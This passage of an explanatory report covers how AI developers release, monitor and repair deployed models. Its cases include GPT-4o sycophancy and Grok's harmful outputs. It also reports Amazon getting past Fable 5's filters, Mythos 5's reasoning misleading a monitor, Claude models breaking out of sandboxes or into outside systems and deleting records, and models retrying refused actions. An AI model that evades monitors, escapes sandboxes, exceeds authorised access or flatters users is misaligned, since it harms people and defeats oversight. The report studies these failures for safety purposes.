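Repairs were much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. It had probably missed some fixes, and it expected more soon because maintainers usually get 90 days to make them. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up.

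Outsiders have had trouble checking the benefits. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic claimed 421 fixes, but after five months the security company VulnCheck found that the entries in Anthropic's public records did not add up to that number. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but that reason does not apply to flaws that everyone has already fixed.

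On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would extend the project to about 150 more organizations. A week later it launched Claude Mythos 5 for selected organizations and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 passes many requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 22 May, Anthropic had written that no company yet had safeguards strong enough for a public release, so it must have changed its assessment within 18 days.

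Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic said that weaker models, including some already public, could do everything in Amazon's report. It also objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often.

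The limited release probably could not have revealed this problem, because the partners were mostly using the model to find vulnerabilities and had no reason to test the filters Anthropic was preparing for the public. Keeping the weights private was valuable because it let Anthropic suspend Fable 5 for 19 days and change its safeguards.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic could not prevent such abilities from spreading by restricting its own model. In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

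In August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained to find vulnerabilities. It planned to publish the weights but gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner, a Beijing-based researcher, who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly delayed the release of weights for safety reasons before. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that by the end of September the weights were public and Anthropic was warning that the model had weak safeguards and hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos. If that assessment is right, defenders had a head start of less than six months.

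AISI's tests suggest a similar gap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights became public in November, five months after the release of Mythos 5. Kimi took over one simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so these results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

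It is uncertain whether the delay prevented much harm. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. His main evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical vulnerabilities and reported hacks then followed in October. At the end of that month, Lambert still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it.

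GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of his claim. Defenders had been using Mythos for months by the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, so a quiet September could mean that people had exaggerated the danger, that the head start had worked, or that attackers needed more than a month to make use of the model.

Anthropic has kept the two-level arrangement. In November, it offered Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organizations and gave the public Fable 5.2, the same model with stronger safeguards. Limited release began as a temporary stage before launch, but it has become a lasting way to give the model's most dangerous abilities to users Anthropic trusts with them.

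## Identify what changes once real users have the system

A general launch opens a model to people its developer did not choose. Even if the weights stay the same, some of those people will talk to the model for hours, try repeatedly to get past its safeguards, connect it to new software or give it problems that nobody tested. The developer may also rewrite the model's instructions or add features. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviors of AI systems "only emerge after deployment". People do often notice these behaviors only after launch, but the cause can exist long before launch, in which case an earlier test might have caught it.

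### How ChatGPT became too agreeable

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

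OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, its staff tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one candidate model. Part of this training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

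The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If a change lowers that weight to 65%, the honest answer still wins, by 0.695 to 0.64. But if two such changes together lower it to 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even though the honest answer would have won in a test of either change alone.

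OpenAI checked the combined model in several ways before launch:

- Its offline evaluations, which run without users and cover such things as math, coding and personality, generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy, although it had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI tracked some other kinds of misbehavior, including deception, but mainly to follow its progress and not to block a launch.
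- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy, though OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while.

OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It launched the model because trial users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

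The user trial had the same weakness as the training, since both relied partly on users' approval, and flattery is a good way to win approval. A larger trial would have measured that approval more precisely without making anyone more suspicious. A limited release like this one should catch common failures, but only if the developer can recognize them.

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because a faster switch might have caused new problems.

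ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Most of those who got the new version probably received nothing worse than empty praise. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger to a user pretending to have an eating disorder. Someone who really had an eating disorder could have received the same reply.

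Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating false things as fact), even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

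These remedies suggest that OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. The cause arose in training, the behavior was common enough for people to notice within days, and the company could have built the missing test. Some testers had noticed part of the sycophancy before users made it impossible to ignore.

OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to recognize that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common even a year before. This made the same fault more dangerous. Telling a programmer that ordinary code is brilliant does little harm, but praising someone's decision to stop taking a prescribed medicine could badly hurt them. A developer that chose its tests based on the previous year's users would have done too little testing of conversations about decisions like stopping a medicine.

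### Long conversations

Personal conversations can also last much longer than a request for a recipe. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short, common exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

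The company published this on 26 August 2025, as news spread of a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April. Edwards (2025) reports in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* that Raine had interacted extensively with ChatGPT. His parents allege that it assisted in his suicide, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. OpenAI's statement about long conversations does not depend on that allegation.

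Conversation length would matter even if a model stayed equally reliable throughout. If a safeguard fails on one message in 1,000, somebody who sends five messages has a 0.5% chance of at least one unsafe answer, while somebody who sends 500 has a 39% chance. OpenAI was describing a further problem, in which the failure rate rises during the conversation. If it rose to one in 100 after the first hundred messages, the person who sends 500 would have a 98% chance of an unsafe answer. A test of single replies would show the developer the initial rate of one in 1,000 but not the later increase.

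*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study by Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), argues that psychological harm from chatbots may build up over repeated use and depends heavily on the person. One affectionate message may be harmless, while hundreds could make a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot. Akpinar and colleagues searched a set of conversations for eight warning signs, such as a chatbot claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human company, and found that the signs clustered. Two models could therefore produce such replies equally often overall, even if one model's were spread across thousands of people and the other's all went to a few.

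Developers can test long conversations before launch once they know that length matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers about suicide 91% of the time, up from 77%, and that OpenAI considered it more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later announced a 50% improvement in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Since scores can't exceed 100%, the earlier score was at most 67%. The newer tests were deliberately difficult, and the models may have differed. Still, a developer that stopped testing after the 95% result would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

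The 2026 tests also covered danger that shows only across separate conversations. For example, a person might show signs in one conversation of wanting to hurt someone, then ask an ordinary-looking question in another a few days later. OpenAI now keeps short, temporary notes about such signs in rare, serious cases. With these changes, the share of safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 52% in tests about harm to others and by 39% in tests about suicide and self-harm.

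### People who keep trying

Ordinary users come across failures by chance, but attackers look for them, learn from each refusal and share whatever works. This can make the failure rate rise quickly even though the model has not changed. If 10,000 people each try ten ways of getting a forbidden answer, and each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, about ten attempts should succeed. If one successful user then posts the wording, all 10,000 can get the answer.

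Amazon researchers got past Claude Fable 5's filters within three days of its public launch. The weakness was there at launch, and more testing might have found it, but Anthropic could not have tried every approach that would occur to millions of people.

Less skilled users can collaborate as well. A researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined about 500 posts on X in which people asked the chatbot Grok for images. The Guardian reports that nearly three-quarters were requests for images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, without their consent. Users coached one another on how to word these requests. Grok's safeguards were weak at the time, so the posts are better evidence of cooperation among users than of what persistence can achieve against strong safeguards.

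### New software around an unchanged model

A pre-launch test measures a model together with the tools and instructions that testers gave it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a modern AI system is rarely just a single model, and that its other parts may change. Better tools can make the same model more capable.

If a model can do each step of a 20-step task 90% of the time, it will complete the whole task only 12% of the time (0.9^20). Suppose someone then writes software that detects a failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the retry is as likely to work as the first try, the model succeeds at each step 99% of the time and completes the task 82% of the time (0.99^20). Software like this could make a model reliable enough to carry out a cyberattack, even if the developer had correctly judged it too unreliable without the software.

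In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the model that imitated the tools in coding sessions became far more convincing when researchers gave it extra resources, such as the original code, without further training. The experiment took place inside OpenAI, so it shows that extra resources can improve a model without retraining, but not how much a released model typically gains in public use.

Extra computing power at the time of use can have the same effect, so anyone relying on an old test needs to know how much computing power and which tools the testers used.

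The software around a model can also lower risk. ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can do this for the models behind the Hugging Face breach, but removing those protections would bring the danger back without any change to the weights.

### Grok's altered instructions

Developers can change a launched chatbot in minutes by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message. xAI rewrote the system prompt of its chatbot Grok several times in 2025.

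At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an xAI update changed how Grok interpreted posts on X. The next day, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that staff noticed the responses that morning and disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

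xAI then ran experiments to find which instructions were responsible, and identified three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread that already contained hate speech, they led Grok to add more.

xAI blamed outdated code that had accidentally restored old instructions, but it had also deliberately changed its current ones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the new version told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could support. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* adds that xAI temporarily withdrew its instructions after the scandal but again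 allowed politically incorrect answers from 15 July. It is unclear how much the deliberate change contributed. Either way, the cause arose long after Grok's launch, so no test at launch could have found it.

xAI could still have tested the new instructions before using them. If its staff could trace the behavior to three sentences afterwards, they could have tried the same sentences on a few hostile threads beforehand. They had reason to, because in May 2025 an employee's unauthorized change had made Grok bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* describes a similar episode in February, when an engineer told Grok to censor posts accusing Elon Musk, xAI's owner, of spreading misinformation. Users were the first to notice on both occasions. After the May case, xAI promised constant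 monitoring and controls against unauthorized changes, but neither would stop a harmful change that the company had authorized.

### Grok's image editor

In late 2025, xAI gave Grok a feature that let people edit photos by describing the change they wanted. Some users asked it to undress women and children in photos on X, and Grok posted the results publicly. SpaceDaily links the large number of these images to the new feature.

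On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson of the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). The feature was already available, so much of this fourteenfold rise came from a change in how people used it. A developer that had looked only at the earlier numbers would have greatly underestimated the possible harm.

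Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

- The Times used AI models to analyze 525,000 images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which studies online abuse, counted men and children as well. From a random sample of 20,000 images it estimated that 65%, or about three million, were sexualized. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear.
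- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of the images in its own collection of more than 20,000 contained people in minimal clothing.

The Center also estimated that more than 23,000 of the sexualized images showed children. It based this figure on 101 images in its sample, so with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging people's ages would add to the uncertainty.

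Fatimah (2026) reported on 3 January, in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, that Grok's account had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". That account mostly posts the chatbot's own output, so this is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew. But Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, and X did not restrict image creation to paying users until 8 January. If the Times' 1.8 million images were spread evenly over the nine days, Grok posted about 600,000 of them in those three days. A quicker response could have prevented a great deal of harm, even without better testing.

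Later in January, X said it would stop Grok's account from making images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly stopped responding to requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards. They also found that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual images in private. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

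Testers could easily have found this problem before the feature's launch by uploading a photograph of a consenting colleague and asking Grok to undress her. Websites for making sexual deepfakes had existed for years, so the demand was already known. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that X never assessed Grok as a risk in its three annual risk reports under EU law, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk.

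Regulators are investigating whether X should have assessed the feature before launching it. The European Commission is examining whether X broke a duty to report on Grok's risks before adding functions that could critically affect the platform's safety (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom is examining a similar duty under British law and had reached no finding by 14 October (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

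### Whether the risks arose after release or only surfaced then

The table gives the dates of cause, discovery and harm for the five cases.

| Case | Cause | Discovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Training, before 24 April 2025 | Clear by 27 April; some testers uneasy before launch | From 24 April |
| ChatGPT's weaker safeguards in long conversations | Probably training, made worse by longer and more personal use | Gradual; disclosed on 26 August 2025 | A lawsuit alleges a death in April 2025 |
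| A way past Fable 5's filters | Before launch in June 2026 | By the third day after launch | None reported |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Update on 7 July 2025 | Morning of 8 July | 8 July |
| Grok's sexualized images | Editing feature, launched by late December 2025 | By 5 January 2026 at the latest | From late December |

All five cases fit the claim that risks surface after release, except that a few of OpenAI's testers suspected a problem early. But in the first three, the cause, or an important part of it, was already in the system at launch. Although the two Grok cases arose after the chatbot's launch, each began with an update or feature that xAI could have tested before releasing it. If a developer counts every change as a launch, these cases also belong partly to pre-launch work.

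Five cases can't show what share of all failures a developer could have caught earlier. They are famous because the public saw the damage, while a fault that testers fix in time rarely makes the news. The right test is also easier to think of afterwards. Testing for undressed photographs was an obvious precaution, but a long conversation that slowly becomes dangerous is harder to imagine. The approach that worked on Fable 5 was one of a vast number of possible approaches.

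The cases suggest different remedies. OpenAI needed to test for sycophancy and take its testers' doubts more seriously. xAI needed to test changes it made in a hurry, and to stop the image editor sooner. Developers have to expect some attacks on filters to succeed after launch, and be ready to respond.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that developers often look for safety in the wrong place. They argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on who is using it, for what and in what setting.

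Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is on the linked page, which is not available to the model that writes the email. To prevent all phishing, the model would have to refuse to write emails, including honest ones. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are better defenses because they can examine the link.

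Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for an accurate summary of a news story and then present it in a misleading way, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help them.

They conclude that red-teaming should find out what new things attackers can do with a model, so that others have time to prepare. It should not test whether people can misuse the model, because they always can. They would rather have outsiders lead this work, since a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it anyway.

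The argument is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it weaker for accidents and bias. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any context. They first put nonconsensual sexual images of adults in the same category, but changed their minds because a model can't verify whether the person has agreed. They add that refusing to make any nude images might still be a reasonable tradeoff, while refusing to write any emails would not be.

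Grok's image editor fits this revised view fairly well. The picture of a woman in a bikini might be a holiday photo she had asked for or an attack on her, and the image alone does not show which. But the requests sometimes included the missing context. Reuters stated in its requests that the people had not consented, and Grok made the images anyway. The sexualized images of children were recognizable as harmful without any context. So a large part of the harm came from faults that xAI could have corrected in the system itself.

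Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. On this view, developers have to decide case by case, and a general rule against either approach is unhelpful.

The reply is most persuasive for abilities that would be dangerous in almost any setting. If a model could guide an untrained person through every step of making and spreading a deadly virus, the developer would not need to know much about its users to see the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were getting materials, working in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. A model that refused all requests useful for those steps would also refuse ordinary requests from biologists.

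That objection was stronger for the models of 2024 than for later ones. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of low added risk from open models, automated searching for software vulnerabilities, has also weakened. By late 2026, a model with public weights could match Claude Mythos 5 in simulated attacks on company networks.

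The harm done by refusing a request depends on how many honest people want the same help. Suppose one request in 100,000 for a business email comes from a criminal. Refusing them all would turn away 99,999 honest people to stop one scam. Now suppose one request in 1,000 for help making a virus more contagious comes from someone who wants to start an epidemic. Refusing would turn away 999 researchers, but it might prevent thousands of deaths, and the developer could give the researchers access after checking who they are. The developer can launch a model that writes business emails and leave most of the defense against scams to mail services. Email scanners can't stop an epidemic, so the developer has to decide how to handle the virus requests before launch.

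## Monitor the released system and act on what is found

A developer that leaves some risks to be handled after launch has to notice when they cause harm. For a popular chatbot, that may mean finding 1,000 dangerous conversations among 100 million ordinary ones. Software has to review most of them, and the developer then has to decide which flagged conversations are dangerous and how to respond.

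### What there is to monitor

NIST's report AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, divides monitoring into six kinds. The team began with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. The participants included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The team followed citations and participants' suggestions to reach a total of 87 papers, then sorted workshop remarks and excerpts from the papers by theme.

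| Kind of monitoring | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Developers often lack reliable correct answers to compare with |
| Operational | Is the service running consistently? | Logs are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Are the answers good, and do people understand the system? | Developers know little about who their users are or what they intend |
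| Security | Can the system withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone monitors it |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Many organizations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people flourish? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not show in any one case |

One fault can involve several kinds of monitoring. If a pharmacy's chatbot starts giving wrong doses, functionality monitoring should detect the errors, and operational monitoring might show that the chatbot had lost its connection to the drug database.

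The most basic problem is a lack of agreed methods. Workshop participants were often unsure what to measure, which tools to trust and what to do when they found something odd. Companies also share information poorly. A developer may not know how a business uses its model, and the business can't see how the model works. Participants added that competition discourages companies from paying for monitoring and from admitting what they find.

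All of this is practitioners' opinion, and none of it tests a method. Still, human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the papers, so researchers may have neglected problems that practitioners meet every day.

### Deciding what to record

A developer first has to define what counts as a failure. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt methods engineers use for machines, and they count bad conduct as a failure even when the result is right. By their definition, an agent has failed if it finishes its task with a password it had no permission to use, but has behaved reliably if it recognizes it can't finish and asks a person for help.

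Under this definition, the developer needs a record of the agent's final reply, which tools it used, what it was permitted to do, and the version of the model and its instructions. Without the version, the developer cannot tell whether a rise in failures began with a particular update.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off the blocking and logging of dangerous exchanges on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people had around 133 million unfiltered exchanges there. Because the system had not logged the suspicious ones, Anthropic could find them only by going back to the raw transcripts. A daily count of alarms might have exposed the problem much sooner, because a filter that usually flags one exchange in 1,000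 and then flags none in a million has probably stopped working.

The developer then has to decide how much of the record to examine. A random sample is enough to measure a common failure. If a chatbot is rude in 1% of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will include about 100 rude ones, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if only 1,000 of 100 million conversations are dangerous, a sample of that size has less than a 10% chance of including one. To find rare cases, the developer needs software that checks every conversation, or at least many more of the kinds most likely to go wrong, such as very long ones.

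### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, checks all 100 million. It detects 90% of the 1,000 dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Those figures sound good, but it flags 900 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so the share of flags that are real is only

900 / (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

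Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000, but there are 100,000 harmless conversations for every dangerous one. If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, the developer needs about 420 people working eight hours to check them all.

A second classifier can do much of that work by rereading the flagged conversations more carefully. If it keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the rest, 810 dangerous conversations and 1,000 harmless ones remain, which eight people can check in a day.

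| | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real | People needed for one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier only | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 420 |
| Second classifier with 1% false alarms | 810 | 1,000 | 45% | 8 |
| Second classifier with 10% false alarms | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% | 45 |

The second classifier can be expensive because it runs on so few conversations. If the first costs a hundredth of a cent per conversation and the second costs ten cents, each costs about $10,000 for this batch. Running the second on every conversation would cost $10 million.

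The 1% figure is probably optimistic. The harmless conversations that the first classifier flagged are the most suspicious-looking ones, such as a novelist's questions about poison, and the second classifier may flag them too. The last row of the table shows the result if the second classifier wrongly keeps 10% of them.

The second classifier also raises the number of missed cases from 100 to 190, and the developer will have trouble measuring that number. About one in a million of the conversations that the first classifier did not flag is dangerous, so someone would have to read around a million to find one. A more practical check is to plant known dangerous examples in the stream and count how many the system catches.

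### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two stages of this kind. The search covered evaluations, training exercises and internal agents, not customers' conversations. The first stage passed on 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), and among these the second stage found the four incidents that the company already knew about, which involved seven runs.

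Only about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that reached the second stage belonged to a known incident. One person spending two minutes on each transcript would have needed roughly 150 working years to read them all. Two minutes is also far too little for runs like these seven, which each lasted about ten hours or more.

Finding all four known incidents is a useful but weak check on the search. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4). Anthropic also already knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

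The company's first search had missed the fourth incident because the AI agent used to find relevant transcripts overlooked a whole set of them. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because it would never have received those transcripts.

The result also depends on which parts of a transcript the monitor reads. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the after-the-fact monitor, which flagged only about 1% of that model's actions. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the internal research model's case, which it caught only because the model had written about the harm it was doing. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning should catch more cases but also raise more false alarms.

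### Human review and severity

People who see mostly false alarms can get used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic found that staff had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training exercises, so those exercises stayed in use longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A developer could also require a second opinion before anyone dismisses the most serious alarms, and mix in known cases to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

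Software and people can also work together after an alarm turns out to be real. After its July incident, UK AISI used automated scans and expert readers to check its other runs for similar behavior.

The reviewers then have to judge how serious each case is. Frequency alone is a poor guide, since two sets of working instructions for making a nerve agent are more urgent than 5,000 rude replies. The developer should also consider whether the harm is continuing and whether it can be undone.

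The harm an incident caused and the harm the same behavior could cause next time deserve separate scores. Claude Opus 4.7 did more damage in Anthropic's tests than Claude Mythos 5, because it downloaded a real company's data and deleted some records. Yet Anthropic was more worried about Mythos 5. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was much harder to deter in its own replays. A severity score based only on damage would have wrongly made Opus 4.7 the first model to fix.

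### Choosing a response

The developer needs to be more certain before taking actions that would do more harm to innocent users. If it blocked every account that the first classifier flagged, it could lock out 100,000 innocent people to stop 900 dangerous ones. Even if it blocked only the accounts that the second classifier also flagged, it would lock out more innocent people than dangerous ones. Withholding a single reply harms an innocent user much less, so software can do that without waiting for a person to review the case.

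Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that can refuse one of the agent's actions and leave the agent free to try something else. After three refusals in a row, it asks the user what to do. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal research model's. In a limited set of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried a slight variation. The stricter filters on the public model Fable 5 would have stopped all three models, but Anthropic leaves them off in cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much of the work.

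The table compares six possible responses. The last column suggests who should have the authority to order each one, on the principle that staff close to the problem should be able to take steps that are easy to reverse.

| Response | Speed | Side effects | Who should authorize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an account | Minutes | Innocent people may lose access, and attackers can open new accounts | A trained reviewer, with a quick appeal to someone else |
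| Add a filter | Hours for a crude one, weeks for a precise one | It refuses some harmless requests | The safety team, or a senior manager if it affects many users |
| Change the standing instructions | Minutes to hours | Behavior may change on unrelated topics | The on-call team, after a short test |
| Roll back | Hours to a day or so | Old faults return, and customers' software may stop working | One executive and a deputy, chosen in advance |
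| Retrain | Weeks or months | The model may lose abilities or gain new faults | The heads of model development and safety together |
| Warn users | Hours | A warning can alarm people or tell attackers about the flaw | The head of safety, after legal advice |

Developers usually need a fast response to limit the damage and a slower one to remove the cause. For example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions overnight before rolling the model back. A developer can also stop an activity before it understands the problem. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first transcripts in its review in which Claude might have reached the internet.

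Of the six, only a warning helps people who have already been harmed. If a chatbot has told a man that his 22-pound dog weighs 48 kilograms, correcting the chatbot won't change the dose he has already written down. The people who need a warning may not be users. Anthropic had to tell organizations that Claude had broken into their systems, and in the milder cases it disclosed in October, it notified each government agency whose website was involved.

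Retraining can correct the cause, but its side effects are hard to predict. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions of it. The first version's training included exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting this. The second version's training left those exercises out and discouraged needless questions. Anthropic released the second version because staff found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The company now considers that choice a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behavior.

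### Turning the failure into a test

After dealing with a failure, the developer should check that later models do not repeat it. Reliability engineers do this with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, in which every failure leads to a diagnosis and a repair. Pan and colleagues add that each repair to an AI system creates a new version, so the developer has to retest whatever the change might have affected. For example, a filter that blocks requests for malware might also stop a hospital's security team from examining a virus on its own network.

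The new test should cover the kind of failure, not just the conversation that revealed it. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It added one to its pre-release tests, then looked for the same recklessness in ordinary software work, using tasks that an agent could complete only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model not involved in any of the four incidents, tried in 70%. Anthropic would not have learned how common the problem was from hacking exercises alone.

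The developer also has to keep some of its new tests out of training. If it trains the model on all of them, a good score may only mean that the model has learned those particular tests.

When Anthropic recreated incidents, another AI system simulated the outside world and tried to provoke bad behavior, so the percentages do not show how often customers would see it. The comparison between models is more useful, though it also depends on how the automated tester works.

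### What monitoring misses

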